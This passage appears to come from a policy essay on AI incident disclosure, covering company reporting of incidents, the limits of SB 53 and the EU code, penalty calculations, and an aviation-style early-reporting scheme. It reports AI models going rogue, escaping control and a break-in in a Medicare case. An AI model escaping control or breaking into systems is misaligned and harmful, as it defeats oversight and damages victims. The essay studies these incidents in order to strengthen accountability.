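Yet disclosure increased as the investigations multiplied. By late September, several other AI companies had reported that their models had gone rogue, according to Condon. OpenAI had introduced a formal process for investigating and publishing incidents. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, 日本時事新聞 reported. Companies have kept disclosing incidents despite the fear of lawsuits, perhaps because Hugging Face and other victims might publish first.

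The disclosures are still incomplete. OpenAI had published only about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to California's investigators. Some of the rest may be trivial or repetitive, but outsiders cannot check. Incidents that never leave a company's own network are the most likely to stay secret, because no victim can report them.

### How the law could reward clear promises and early disclosure

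SB 53 and the EU's code already prevent companies from promising nothing by setting minimum content for their frameworks, but neither prevents vague wording. Legislators could write a stronger rule that requires each framework to name its tests, the results that trigger action and the people who decide. The rule could also require a company to state when it would pause development, or admit that it hasn't promised to. Customers and investors could then compare companies directly, and dropping a commitment would at least embarrass the company.

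Penalties for hiding an incident have to be large enough that a company expects to lose more by hiding it than by disclosing it. Suppose disclosing an escape brings a 50% chance of a case that costs the company $10 million, for an expected cost of $5 million. If silence carries a 10% chance of getting caught, it is cheaper than disclosure unless getting caught costs more than $50 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low to change that, although a company preparing to sell shares also has to worry about its investors.

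A law can also encourage companies to disclose incidents promptly by reducing penalties for those that do. The Federal Aviation Administration has long taken this approach with pilots. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to a confidential safety system within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a company that reports an escape within 15 days and preserves the evidence. OpenAI would not have qualified in the Medicare case, because it told the Australian government at least 29 days after its staff had documented the break-in.

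The protection should reduce penalties without granting immunity. Otherwise, a company could run a reckless test, report the damage and owe nothing. Victims should keep their right to compensation, and a judge should still be able to order the company to fix the fault. A company that repeatedly reports the same kind of escape should also get less credit each time.
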